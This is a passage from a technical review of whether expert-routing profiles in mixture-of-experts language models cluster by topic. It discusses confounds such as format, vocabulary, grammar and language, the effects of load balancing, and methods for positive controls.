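A corpus in which topic and format vary together could mislead in the opposite direction. If all the medical texts were dialogues and all the legal texts were encyclopaedia passages, the same router could produce two clean clusters, and the researcher would attribute the separation to topic when it came mostly from format.

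A stricter test is to train a classifier to tell medicine from law using expert activation profiles. The researcher trains it on exam questions and encyclopaedia passages, tests it on dialogues, and then repeats this with each of the other formats held out. High accuracy on the held-out format means that topic shifts the routing in a similar way across formats. If accuracy is high within each format but only 50% on the held-out one, no better than guessing, the classifier has probably learned cues specific to each format, such as the stock phrases of legal exam questions.

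Each combination of topic and format also needs texts from several sources. If every medical dialogue came from one clinic and every legal dialogue from one online forum, source would still vary with topic. A language model could rewrite each passage in all three formats, so that the facts stay the same and one model writes every text, but the results would then apply only to that model's prose. The three versions of a passage should stay together in cross-validation and permutation tests, like windows from one document.

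Zhou and colleagues found that format as well as subject affects which neurons matter most, but they did not cluster activation profiles.

### Subtracting what the tokens predict

A token baseline estimates how much of a profile follows from the text's vocabulary alone. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the researcher measures how often layer $\ell$ selects expert $e$ when it processes that token away from the text under study. Call this fraction $r_{\ell,e}(v)$. For a text with tokens $v_1, \ldots, v_T$, the predicted profile and the residual are

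$$\hat{x}_{\ell,e} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\ell,e}(v_t), \qquad u_{\ell,e} = x_{\ell,e} - \hat{x}_{\ell,e}$$

The researcher then clusters the residuals. This design is also based on reasoning, since no study appears to have applied it to the profiles of whole texts.

For example, suppose a router sends the token "cell" to one expert 30% of the time and every other token 10% of the time. A 500-token medical text that contains "cell" ten times has a predicted entry of (10 × 0.3 + 490 × 0.1) / 500, or 0.104, for that expert. If the expert handled 65 of the tokens, the actual entry is 0.13 and the residual is 0.026. That is about twice the typical sampling error at this length, so one text would be weak evidence, but the same excess across many medical texts would be good evidence that context affects the routing.

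There are two ways to measure $r$. One is to place each token after a short neutral prefix and record only that token's routing. The prefix avoids the unusual hidden state of a first token. The other is to average each token's routing over a large reference corpus that excludes the texts to be clustered. This gives more natural contexts, but a word like "plaintiff" occurs almost entirely in legal ones. Its average therefore already includes the effect of legal context, and subtracting it removes some of the topic signal. Clusters that remain after subtracting either estimate would be more convincing than clusters that remain with only one.

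The residuals in each layer sum to zero and can be negative, so we can compare them with Euclidean distance but not Jensen–Shannon divergence. We can check the code on the hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4, where the residuals should be exactly zero because routing depends only on the token.

If the clusters disappear after the subtraction, the routing may still reflect topic, because vocabulary is a large part of what makes a text legal or medical. But the routing would then provide little information beyond word frequencies. If the clusters remain, the routing depends on context, which includes grammar and format as well as subject. The subtraction is therefore most useful on a crossed corpus.

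Lasy and colleagues compared token statistics with other predictors of individual routing decisions. For each token in the vocabulary, they recorded which experts the router selected most often, then used this record to predict selections on other text. They did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The remaining predictors use the hidden state, which contains information about context as well as the token. The table gives each predictor's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted.

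| Predictor | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest entries of the hidden state | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest principal components of the hidden state | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Both models select one eighth of the experts in each layer, so predicting that every expert is always active would score about 0.22 if all experts were used equally often. Predicting the active experts from the token alone scores only slightly higher in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The token is much more predictive in OLMoE, so vocabulary is a stronger alternative explanation for clusters there, including the groups in Avinash's experiment.

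The importance of the current token also varies with depth. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers, its score was 0.47 at layer 4, 0.30 at layer 12, and 0.37 at layer 20.

These scores do not show how well a token baseline would predict whole profiles. Errors on single tokens partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of tokens, so a baseline that predicts selections poorly could still predict profiles well. The gap between token statistics and sparse autoencoder features is also not a measure of topic, because the features may represent grammar or position in a list.

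Zhou and colleagues controlled for vocabulary differently, keeping only the tokens that occurred in all of their text groups. This left 6 to 11 distinct tokens, depending on the model. The sets of most important neurons still overlapped 37 to 43 percentage points more within a domain than between domains. That was 74% to 91% of the gap with all tokens, so most of the difference did not depend on domain-specific words. However, their measure combines routing with the strength of each neuron's contribution, and their domains also differ in format and language.

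The same restriction would be easy to apply to activation profiles, but a researcher would have to pool several windows or use longer ones. Zhou and colleagues' shared tokens covered 9% to 16% of positions, which would leave only about 45 to 83 tokens in a 512-token window. Domains in a single language should share more tokens than theirs did.

### The same word in different contexts

Controlled pairs of sentences can show whether routing responds to meaning. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, used 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word in either the same sense or different senses. For example, "carry" has different senses in a sentence about camping gear and in "sound carries well over water". They prompted six models to define the word in its context and counted how many experts the two sentences shared in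 each layer.

If a layer selects $k$ of $E$ experts and the two sentences have $o$ in common, their overlap score is

$$\frac{o/k - k/E}{1 - k/E}$$

The chance-corrected overlap score is 0 when two selections share as many experts as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two selections with four experts in common would score 0.48.

In all six models, the score was higher when the word had the same sense (p < 0.001). The difference averaged only hundredths of a point across layers and was largest in the middle layers. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

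Different senses of a word often come with different grammar. "Carry" takes an object in the camping sentence but not in the one about sound, so syntax could explain some of the difference. Olson and colleagues' other experiment avoids most of this problem by changing only one word in a sentence. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or with "notable", which doesn't. Words with equivalent meanings again shared more experts in every model (p < 0.0001). But a router that ignored context could also produce this result if the model represents "glorious" and "splendid" as similar tokens.

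The experiments are stronger together, because syntax is unlikely to explain the substitution results and token similarity can't explain why two uses of one word are routed differently. They show that meaning slightly affects how single words are routed. Many small shifts in the same direction could add up across a long text, but the experiments don't show that a text's subject affects routing.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing for topic by putting the same words into different kinds of text. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, but the overlap declined in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts.

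This suggests a strict test that no study appears to have run at scale. A researcher could place one fixed passage after many medical and many legal introductions, and build profiles from the passage alone. Because the passage's vocabulary, syntax and length would stay the same, only the preceding context could cause its profiles to separate by the subject of the introduction. Writing introductions on both subjects as dialogues and as encyclopaedia prose would then separate the effect of topic from that of format.

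Routing can depend on context other than topic, such as the reasoning-effort setting. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the expert selections that produced identical tokens in many answers. At the marker that opens the final response in gpt-oss models, the selections separated low, medium and high effort settings almost perfectly, with less than 1% mixing. The effort setting should therefore be the same for all domains.

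At the marker that ends a Qwen model's turn, fewer than 5% of nearest neighbours came from a different mathematics problem. The control is weaker here than it looks, because the model selects the experts that produce a token while processing the previous token, which could be the last character of an answer and differ between problems.

### Grammar

*EMO* reports that experts in standard models specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Such routing could still produce clusters that match domains, because domains differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, dialogues contain more question marks than encyclopaedia articles, and legal prose has its own sentence structure.

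The same punctuation mark can also go to different experts depending on how it is used. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found distinct sequences of experts for colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something, and colons in clock times. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found that the three uses went to different experts at 26 of the 32 layers they examined. Code and prose would contain these uses in different proportions, so their profiles could differ even after a researcher had matched the number of colons.

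One control is to give every text the same mix of parts of speech. For each part of speech $g$, let $x^{(g)}_{\ell,e}$ be the fraction of the text's tokens of that type that used the expert, and $w_g$ the type's share of the whole corpus. The adjusted profile is

$$x^{\text{adj}}_{\ell,e} = \sum_g w_g \, x^{(g)}_{\ell,e}$$

Suppose an expert handles 40% of punctuation tokens and 10% of all other tokens. It would process 17.5% of the tokens in a dialogue that is one quarter punctuation, but only 13% of those in an article that is one tenth punctuation. If punctuation makes up 15% of the corpus, reweighting both texts to that share removes the difference, giving 14.5% for each. No study appears to have tested domain clusters this way. The adjustment doesn't correct for differences in word order or sentence structure. It also makes the profiles noisier when a text has few tokens of some type,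 so rare types need to be merged.

Xiros, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magnitude*, provide a way to see which layers are most sensitive to part of speech. For each part of speech, they compute the entropy $H$ of its distribution over experts and define a specialisation score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 E}$$

The score is 0 if the tokens spread evenly across experts and 1 if they all go to one expert. In a small model with eight experts per layer and a custom router, the average score was 0.18 for nouns and 0.43 for determiners such as "the". Scores were higher with this router than with a standard one for every part of speech plotted, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

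*EMO* could also help check the clustering test. During training, its router picks a pool of experts for each document, say 32 of 128, and restricts all of the document's tokens to that pool. The developers released the model alongside a standard one with the same architecture and training data. A test that measures topic should find a stronger topic effect in *EMO* than in the standard model. If it found similar effects in both, it would probably be picking up something else, such as differences in punctuation.

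### Language at different depths

Multilingual studies show that translations of the same text can look separate in one part of a model and alike in another. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) held topic constant by comparing translations of the same passages in English and 12 other languages. The study averaged the routing weights over each text and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each translation and the English version, correcting for how concentrated the routing was in each layer.

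In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and much lower in between. Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b showed broadly the same U shape. OLMoE, which was trained mostly on English data, showed it for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Languages that a model handled badly, such as Bambara, stayed far from English in all layers.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. In six models, they split each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. The second part held most of the information about language, token identity and position, especially in the middle layers. Athmaram and colleagues also found that only 3 of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B separated languages, though they measured this at a single token position.

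Language still has some effect, even in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found that related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, remained closer to each other there than to unrelated ones. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also reports more similar routing between languages from the same family or with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian. A corpus with legal texts in Russian and medical texts in English could therefore form two clusters at any depth.

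In Bandarkar and colleagues' study, domains showed the opposite pattern to languages, though a weaker one. Medical and mathematical texts diverged most from general English text in the middle layers. This is a reason to look for topic there, but format could explain some of the difference, because the medical and mathematical texts were sets of instructions and problems, while the general text was translation material.

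If a corpus has to include several languages, the researcher can use translations to cross language with topic, as with format. They can then check whether a French legal text is closer to English legal texts than to French medical ones.

### Which tokens and layers to cluster

A text's author can affect its routing as much as its content does. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. They compared the experts that accounted for 80% of each solution's selections. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Two solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped far more.

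This experiment used only texts about competition mathematics, so it doesn't show that routing fails to separate mathematics from law. The 60% overlap is also hard to interpret, because random sets of this kind would overlap by about two thirds if routing were even.

The result shows that a profile depends on how an author writes, even when the problem is the same. If one model wrote all the legal texts and another all the medical ones, the clusters could reflect authorship rather than domain. Each domain should therefore include texts by many people, or by the same set of models. Clusters also may not follow individual problems or other very fine topics.

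Results also depend on whether expert use is measured on the prompt or the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired requests: explanations of different concepts in the same style, explanations of one concept in plain and in mathematical language, and competition problems to solve in different languages. While the model processed the prompts, expert use was nearly identical within each pair. As it wrote the answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts did not predict which.

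Requests like these may share much of their wording, which could explain some of the similarity between prompts. Even so, a researcher studying answers should record them in full and compare profiles at several lengths.

Routing at the end of an answer may also depend on what the model concludes. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem and recorded routing over the first 16 tokens of the final answer. Answers with similar routing tended to reach the same conclusion, while 16-token windows from random positions showed no such pattern. Profiles built from the last few tokens of answers to exam questions could therefore cluster by the option the model chose. Excluding the final answer from the count avoids this.

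Two texts can have similar routing in the late layers even when their routing differs in other layers. Wang and colleagues ran a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon through gpt-oss-20b and found nearly identical expert use in the later layers. They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. This increased the model's prediction loss by less than 10% on prompts about four topics. The removed experts mattered much more once the text included an answer, and the routing for the two original texts diverged as the model wrote.

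Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers are already preparing the first tokens of the reply, which are the same for almost every prompt in gpt-oss. As evidence, they found that the effect was weaker without the chat template and that there was no comparable collapse in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-PT, an instruction-tuned model that does not write out its reasoning first. For gpt-oss, it makes sense to leave out the last few layers when clustering prompts, because their near-identical rows would raise the similarity of every pair of texts, or to cluster the answers instead.

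For most models, the middle layers are the best place to look for topic, because token identity and language generally have less influence there and word meaning has more. But in the 35-billion-parameter model that separated Wikipedia from code, the divergence was largest in the last layer, though vocabulary or format could explain that peak. Computing the topic and format sums of squares separately for each layer on a crossed corpus could show which layers best reflect topic in a particular model.

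## Why similar texts use similar experts, and why models differ

In a standard mixture-of-experts layer, the text affects the router's choice of experts only through each token's hidden state. Two texts can therefore have different activation profiles only if their hidden states differ. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism. If so, a clustering test that recovers domains may only be detecting groups that already exist in the hidden states. A test that fails to recover domains is also hard to interpret, because some common training methods remove domain information from the routing.

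### From hidden states to router scores

The router computes its scores as $s = Wh$, so the scores of two tokens differ by $W(h_i - h_j)$. Tokens with similar hidden states therefore get similar scores, unless the router greatly magnifies the difference.

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 1 puts a limit on that magnification. It starts from the hidden states of many tokens and finds the $r$ directions that account for most of their size. (The method is singular value decomposition, which resembles PCA but does not subtract the mean.) If $\Pi_r h$ is the part of a hidden state that lies along these main directions, then for any two tokens

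$$\lVert Wh_i - Wh_j \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi_r \rVert \, \lVert \Pi_r(h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

The factor $\lVert W\Pi_r \rVert$ is the most the router can stretch a vector along the main directions. The last term is the residual from all other directions. The bound follows from splitting $h_i - h_j$ into these two parts, multiplying each by $W$, and applying the triangle inequality.

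When the residual is small, tokens that are close along the main directions must get similar scores. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with $r$ = 1,200, the differences between hidden states lay almost entirely along the main directions.

Similar scores don't imply similar hidden states. Suppose the toy router from the first section receives hidden states with a third number, which it ignores. The hidden states (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) are far apart but get identical scores. Moving from (2, 1, 0) to (2.1, 1, 0), by contrast, changes no score by more than 0.1. In the middle layers of five models, Wang and colleagues found that tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with very different hidden states could have either similar or different scores. Their plots therefore show that similar hidden states aren't necessary for similar expert use, although they describe hidden-state similarity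 as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain it.

Similar scores do not guarantee the same experts, because top-k routing has a sharp cutoff. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and −2 and k = 2, that gap is 1, so changes below 0.5 do not alter the selection.

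Changes in the hidden state affect the choice of lower-ranked experts more than that of top-ranked ones. When Wang and colleagues reduced hidden states from 2,048 directions to the 1,200 main ones, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may only have reordered the selected experts. Where one expert replaced another, many of the changes should cancel out over a long text, so a text's profile can be more stable than the selections for individual tokens.

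### From single tokens to whole texts

Wang and colleagues also compared whole texts. They ran 100 texts from OpenWebText (web pages) and 100 from Nemotron-CC-Math (mathematical texts) through five models. For each pair of texts, they computed the cosine similarity of the expert counts in the middle layer. They then scaled each token's hidden state to length 1, averaged these over each text, and computed the cosine similarity of the averages.

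The two similarities were strongly correlated in all five models. Pairs of a web page and a mathematical text tended to have less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. Wang and colleagues see this as a simple explanation for domain specialisation, in which texts from different domains use different experts because their hidden states differ. In some models, texts with dissimilar hidden states could still use similar experts, as with single tokens.

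Proposition 1 does not guarantee this empirical finding, because two texts can have average hidden states that point in the same direction but entirely different profiles. Suppose hidden states are arrows of length 1 in a plane, k = 1, and the rows of the router matrix point at 0°, 60° and −60°. All tokens of text X point at 0°, so they all go to expert 1. Half the tokens of text Y point at 60° and half at −60°, so they go to experts 2 and 3. Both averages point at 0°, so the hidden-state similarity is 1, but the profile similarity is 0. The strong correlation in real models suggests that such cases are not typical.

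### Comparing the two sets of clusters

A researcher who finds clusters that match domains in activation profiles should check whether hidden states form the same clusters. The comparison is fair only if both come from the same layers and tokens. The researcher can average the hidden states that enter each router for each text, then cluster the averages with the same algorithm and number of clusters used for the profiles. Two scores can measure how well each clustering matches the domain labels, and a third can measure how well the clusterings match each other.

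In a layer with ordinary top-k routing, the hidden states of a text's tokens completely determine its expert counts, so the profile can't contain more information about the domain than the full set of hidden states does. The profile can still produce better clusters than the average hidden state, because averaging discards information and because the largest differences between hidden states may have nothing to do with domain. For example, if a text's language mostly affected the part of the hidden state that has no effect on routing, which Ye and colleagues call the content channel, hidden states might cluster by language while profiles cluster by subject.

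It is therefore useful to cluster a third set of vectors, which contains only the part of the hidden state that can affect routing. Labzin and colleagues isolate this part by subtracting the router's average row from every row, because raising every expert's score equally doesn't change which experts are selected. With E experts, this leaves at most E − 1 directions, or 63 for OLMoE.

These directions differ from the ones in which hidden states vary most. Labzin and colleagues trained one decoder to reconstruct the router's scores from the 63 routing directions and another to reconstruct them from the first 63 principal components. In OLMoE, the first decoder recovered 99.8% of the selected experts and the second 67%. In Phi-tiny-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, the figures were 98.9% and 41%. Reducing hidden states to a few dozen principal components before clustering could therefore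 remove much of the information that determines routing. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who kept 1,200 main directions.

In *Tight Clusters Make Specialized Experts*, Nielsen, Abdullaev and colleagues (2025) point to another reason ordinary clustering might miss groups. They treat the router as a classifier that groups similar tokens, and expect different groups to be compact along different features. For example, legal tokens might be alike in one set of features and code tokens in another, so a distance that weights all features equally could hide both groups.

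If the profiles, the full hidden states and the routing part of the hidden states all produce the same domain clusters, the profiles are a compact record of groups that the hidden states already contain. If the routing part produces the clusters but the full hidden states do not, the router responds to domain-related differences that other variation obscures. If the full hidden states and the routing part both produce them but the profiles do not, the information was probably lost at the top-k cutoff or in the sampling noise of short texts.

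### Whether hidden states explain specialisation away

Proposition 1 identifies the immediate cause of a routing decision, but it treats the hidden states as given. Training simultaneously adjusts the router, the experts and the earlier layers that produce the hidden states. The way the model uses its experts may therefore partly determine how the hidden states are arranged.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows how a router and its experts become linked during training. When a token with hidden state $h$ goes to expert $i$, the prediction error changes row $i$ of the router and each row of the expert's input weights by a multiple of $h$, though the multiples can differ. Over many steps, the router's row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert has received.

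This predicts that an expert should respond more strongly to tokens for which it has a high router score. Ahrac and colleagues tested the prediction on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. In all three models, tokens with higher scores produced stronger signals in the expert's input neurons. This shows that experts adapt to the tokens they receive, but the experiment did not compare domains, so it does not show whether they adapt to a subject.

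Ahrac and colleagues also replaced the learned router in a small model with a version of k-means. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each new token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its hidden state. After training, the model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for an otherwise similar model with a learned router. Routers may therefore mostly learn to cluster hidden states.

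The hidden-state explanation is compatible with real specialisation. Legal tokens may go to the same experts because their hidden states are similar, and those experts may then adapt to legal text. But Wang and colleagues' argument weakens the case for treating profiles that vary by domain as evidence that a router has learned to divide work by subject, since even an untrained router would send similar hidden states to similar experts.

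A researcher could measure how much the learned router contributes by comparing it with random ones. They would replace $W$ with a random matrix of the same size and use the recorded hidden states to calculate which experts it would select, without changing the model's actual run. They could add a bias to each expert's score so that the random router's load on each expert matches the real router's. If many such random routers produced profiles that matched the domains as well as the real ones, the clusters would be no evidence that the router had learned anything about domain. If the real profiles matched much better, training would have made the router more sensitive to domain differences.

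### Why an earlier comparison found different clusters

Li and Zhou found that routing weights and hidden states produce quite different clusters. This need not conflict with this account, because they took routing weights from all layers but hidden states only from the last. A router in layer 5 uses the hidden state at layer 5, so Proposition 1 does not imply that its choices will resemble the hidden state at layer 28.

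Li and Zhou also used only the last token of each text, while Wang and colleagues averaged over all tokens in a single layer. Li and Zhou's other results show how much these choices matter. The next table gives DeepSeekMoE-16B's average rank correlations with human ratings of sentence pairs, again with the one-word prompt.

| Vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, final layer | 0.60 | 0.33 |
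| Hidden state, average over layers | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Routing weights, all layers | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Averaging over tokens lowered the score of the final layer's hidden state by 0.27 but barely changed the score of the average over layers. On the last token alone, routing weights and the final layer's hidden state scored almost the same. The choice of layers and tokens can therefore matter more than the choice between routing weights and hidden states.

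These scores compare each vector with human ratings, not with the other vectors, so they can't show how much the mismatch in layers contributes to the different clusters. A direct test would cluster routing weights and hidden states from the same layer, first for the last token and then averaged over the text. If the adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings rose well above the original 0.29, the mismatch would explain much of the disagreement. If it stayed low, a more likely explanation would be that the hidden states vary mostly in directions that don't affect routing.

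### How load balancing can hide a domain

If the router is insensitive to the directions that distinguish law from medicine, the profiles will not separate the two subjects, even if the hidden states separate them clearly. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives one reason why this might happen. In its model, each hidden state is $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens in a batch and the individual parts $\xi_i$ average to zero. The balancing loss is the squared distance between the batch's average softmax weights and equal weights of 1/E.

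When all scores are small, the softmax weight of expert $e$ is approximately

$$p_e \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{s_e - \bar{s}}{E}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over experts. Averaging over the batch removes the individual parts and leaves only the effect of $\mu$. The balancing loss is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{E^2} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left[ (W\mu)_e - \overline{W\mu} \right]^2$$

which is zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score. An equal addition changes no selection, so a router that minimises this loss ignores whatever all the tokens have in common.

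The part that tokens share depends on the batch. In a batch of only legal text, it is $\mu + d_{\text{law}}$, where $d_{\text{law}}$ is the part that legal tokens share. In a medical batch, it is $\mu + d_{\text{medicine}}$. If the router has to balance each batch separately, each of these shared parts must add the same amount to every expert's score, and so must their difference, $d_{\text{law}} - d_{\text{medicine}}$. The router then cannot use the average difference between the two domains to choose experts. In a large mixed batch, the domain parts belong to the variation between individual tokens and cancel out, so balancing does not constrain them in this way.

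Proposition 2 assumes small scores and a router trained only to balance its load. Real training also rewards accurate prediction, so Wang and colleagues expect it to weaken shared directions without removing them. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing penalty, but not in Trinity-Mini or Moonlight, whose developers did not. However, the models also differ in their optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

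In a more controlled comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two small models from the same starting parameters. One used a balancing penalty and a penalty on large router scores, and the other used adjustable biases instead. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between the router's rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalties and 0.13 to 0.32 with the biases. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the balancing penalty erodes specialisation.

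Similar rows are not enough to establish this. A component that all rows share adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the softmax weights or which experts are selected. A large shared component could make the rows look alike without changing the differences that determine routing. Subtracting the average row before comparing the rows, as Labzin and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

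### Balancing over small and large batches

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how the number of texts used to calculate the balancing penalty affects routing. Developers split each training batch among many processors, so each processor may handle a micro-batch of only a few sequences, often from the same domain. Many training frameworks calculate the penalty separately for each micro-batch and then average the results.

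This penalises specialisation. For example, suppose a layer has two experts and k = 1. It sends 90% of legal tokens to expert 1 and 90% of code tokens to expert 2, and its average softmax weights match these shares. In a batch that is half law and half code, the load is even and the penalty is at its minimum of 1. In a micro-batch of legal text, the penalty is 2 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64, although the routing is the same.

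Qiu and colleagues address this by having the processors share their expert counts, so that the penalty applies to the whole batch. They trained models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters and compared expert use on text from several domains. With micro-batch balancing, expert use was nearly even on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. When they balanced over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics.

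Larger batches also contain more tokens, which could help by making the load estimates less noisy. To separate this from the effect of diversity, Qiu and colleagues computed the penalty on a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as a micro-batch. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 8.167 with micro-batches, 8.038 with the whole batch and 8.041 with the random sample. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from a more diverse mix of tokens. They measured only perplexity in this experiment and did not repeat the comparison of expert use.

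Starting with micro-batch balancing had a lasting effect. With longer training, perplexity was 7.383 when balancing used micro-batches throughout and 7.199 when it used the whole batch throughout. Switching from micro-batches to the whole batch after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, just over half the improvement from using the whole batch throughout. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to routing choices that become fixed early in training.

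A failure to find domain clusters in a model with micro-batch balancing may therefore reflect how its developers balanced the load more than how mixture-of-experts models behave in general. The same applies to models that balance with biases instead of a penalty, because those biases also depend on a measured load. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, models with bias-based balancing had a perplexity of 8.521 when balanced over micro-batches and 8.080 when balanced over the whole batch.

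Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of specialisation relies mainly on how often each expert is selected. Some of the specialisation may also reflect language, since Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instruction data shared many of their most-used experts. Their results show that balancing affects how strongly routing differs between kinds of text, but they do not show that whole-batch balancing makes routing follow subject.

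### Experts that start as copies

The way developers initialise the experts may matter too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak specialisation of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, is probably due to sparse upcycling, which starts all experts as copies of one feed-forward network. Qiu and colleagues attribute the weak specialisation to micro-batch balancing. Deciding between these explanations would require training models that differ only in initialisation or only in balancing.

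There is a good reason to expect copied experts to specialise slowly at first. If every expert computes the same function $F$ and the selected weights add up to 1, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} p_i F(h) = F(h)$$

whichever experts the router selects. At that point, the prediction error gives the router no reason to prefer one expert over another. The copies begin to diverge only because they receive different tokens and different weights.

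*SPRI* (2026), which proposes a new way to initialise copied experts, notes that duplicates lack diversity. Developers have tried adding noise or resetting some of the copied parameters, but this can damage what the original network had learned. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) resets part of each expert and reports domain specialisation in layers throughout a 24-layer model. This suggests that upcycled models can still develop domain-specific routing if the copies differ enough at the start.

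### Using known domains as a positive control

A failed clustering test could also mean that the test is too weak. A positive control, a case where the correct answer is known to be yes, can reveal this. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built models to compare load-balancing methods, but these models could serve as positive controls.

The training data consists of equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages: German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each language counts as a domain. The main model has a single mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts and k = 4, so each language can have four experts of its own.

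In one version of the model, a reference router assigns these experts by rule. Digits, punctuation and many names occur in several languages, so Falke and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict a token's language without seeing its context. If the classifier predicted the language correctly and with high confidence, the token could go only to that language's four experts. The model learned where to send the other tokens. The best results came from treating about half the tokens as language-specific. This version predicted text better than every model with a fully learned router.

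To measure specialisation, Falke and colleagues use routing purity, the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d \frac{n_{i,d}}{n_i}$$

Here $n_{i,d}$ is the number of language-specific tokens from domain $d$ that expert $i$ receives, and $n_i$ is its total across all domains. With eight languages as the domains, purity is 1 if every expert receives tokens from only one language and 1/8 if every expert receives equal numbers from all eight. Another measure, utilisation, is highest when all experts receive equal numbers of tokens.

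Falke and colleagues trained models with 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope, where scope is the number of sequences over which the model balances its load. When the scope was one sequence, weaker balancing raised purity but lowered utilisation by a similar amount. With scopes of up to 64 sequences, models could achieve both high purity and high utilisation. At large scopes, the choice among four balancing methods made little difference. Limiting the number of tokens each expert could process, and dropping the excess, reduced the highest purity any model reached.

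A larger scope also helped in models with 9.6 billion parameters, trained on an ordinary mix of data. Increasing it from 4 to 64 sequences improved prediction, especially on specialised text such as mathematics, while utilisation stayed at about 0.96. Because this data had no reference router, the result confirms the effect on prediction but doesn't directly measure domain specialisation at that size.

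To use the testbed as a positive control, a researcher would run held-out articles through the reference-router model, build activation profiles from windows of equal length, and cluster them without the language labels. If half of each text's tokens are language-specific and the rest are spread evenly over the 32 experts, each of the language's own experts would process 56% of the tokens and every other expert 6%. The cosine similarity would be about 0.27 between texts in different languages and close to 1 between long texts in the same language. A method that can't recover eight clusters from such profiles is not sensitive enough for its null results to be informative.

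Purity depends on whether the shared tokens are counted. In the same example, purity is 1 for the language-specific tokens, but when all tokens are counted, each expert gets only 56% of its tokens from its own language.

Models with learned routers provide a harder test. A researcher could compare two models that differ only in balancing scope, one balanced over single sequences and the other over 64 sequences. If the second model has higher purity, the method should find clearer language clusters in it. A deeper model is more suitable for testing individual layers. In an eight-layer version with four mixture-of-experts layers, purity was low in the first of these layers under every setting and much higher in the last.

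Separating languages with different scripts is much easier than separating law from medicine in English, because most tokens are enough on their own to identify the language. The researcher can make the control harder by replacing the recorded selections of randomly chosen tokens with those of tokens from all eight languages. If only a tenth of the tokens in each window kept their original selections, a language's own experts would each process about 17% of the tokens and the others about 12%. In a 512-token window, the typical sampling error for each expert would be about 1.5 percentage points. Increasing the replaced share until the clusters disappear would show how small a domain difference the method can detect.

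## Whether single experts belong to a domain

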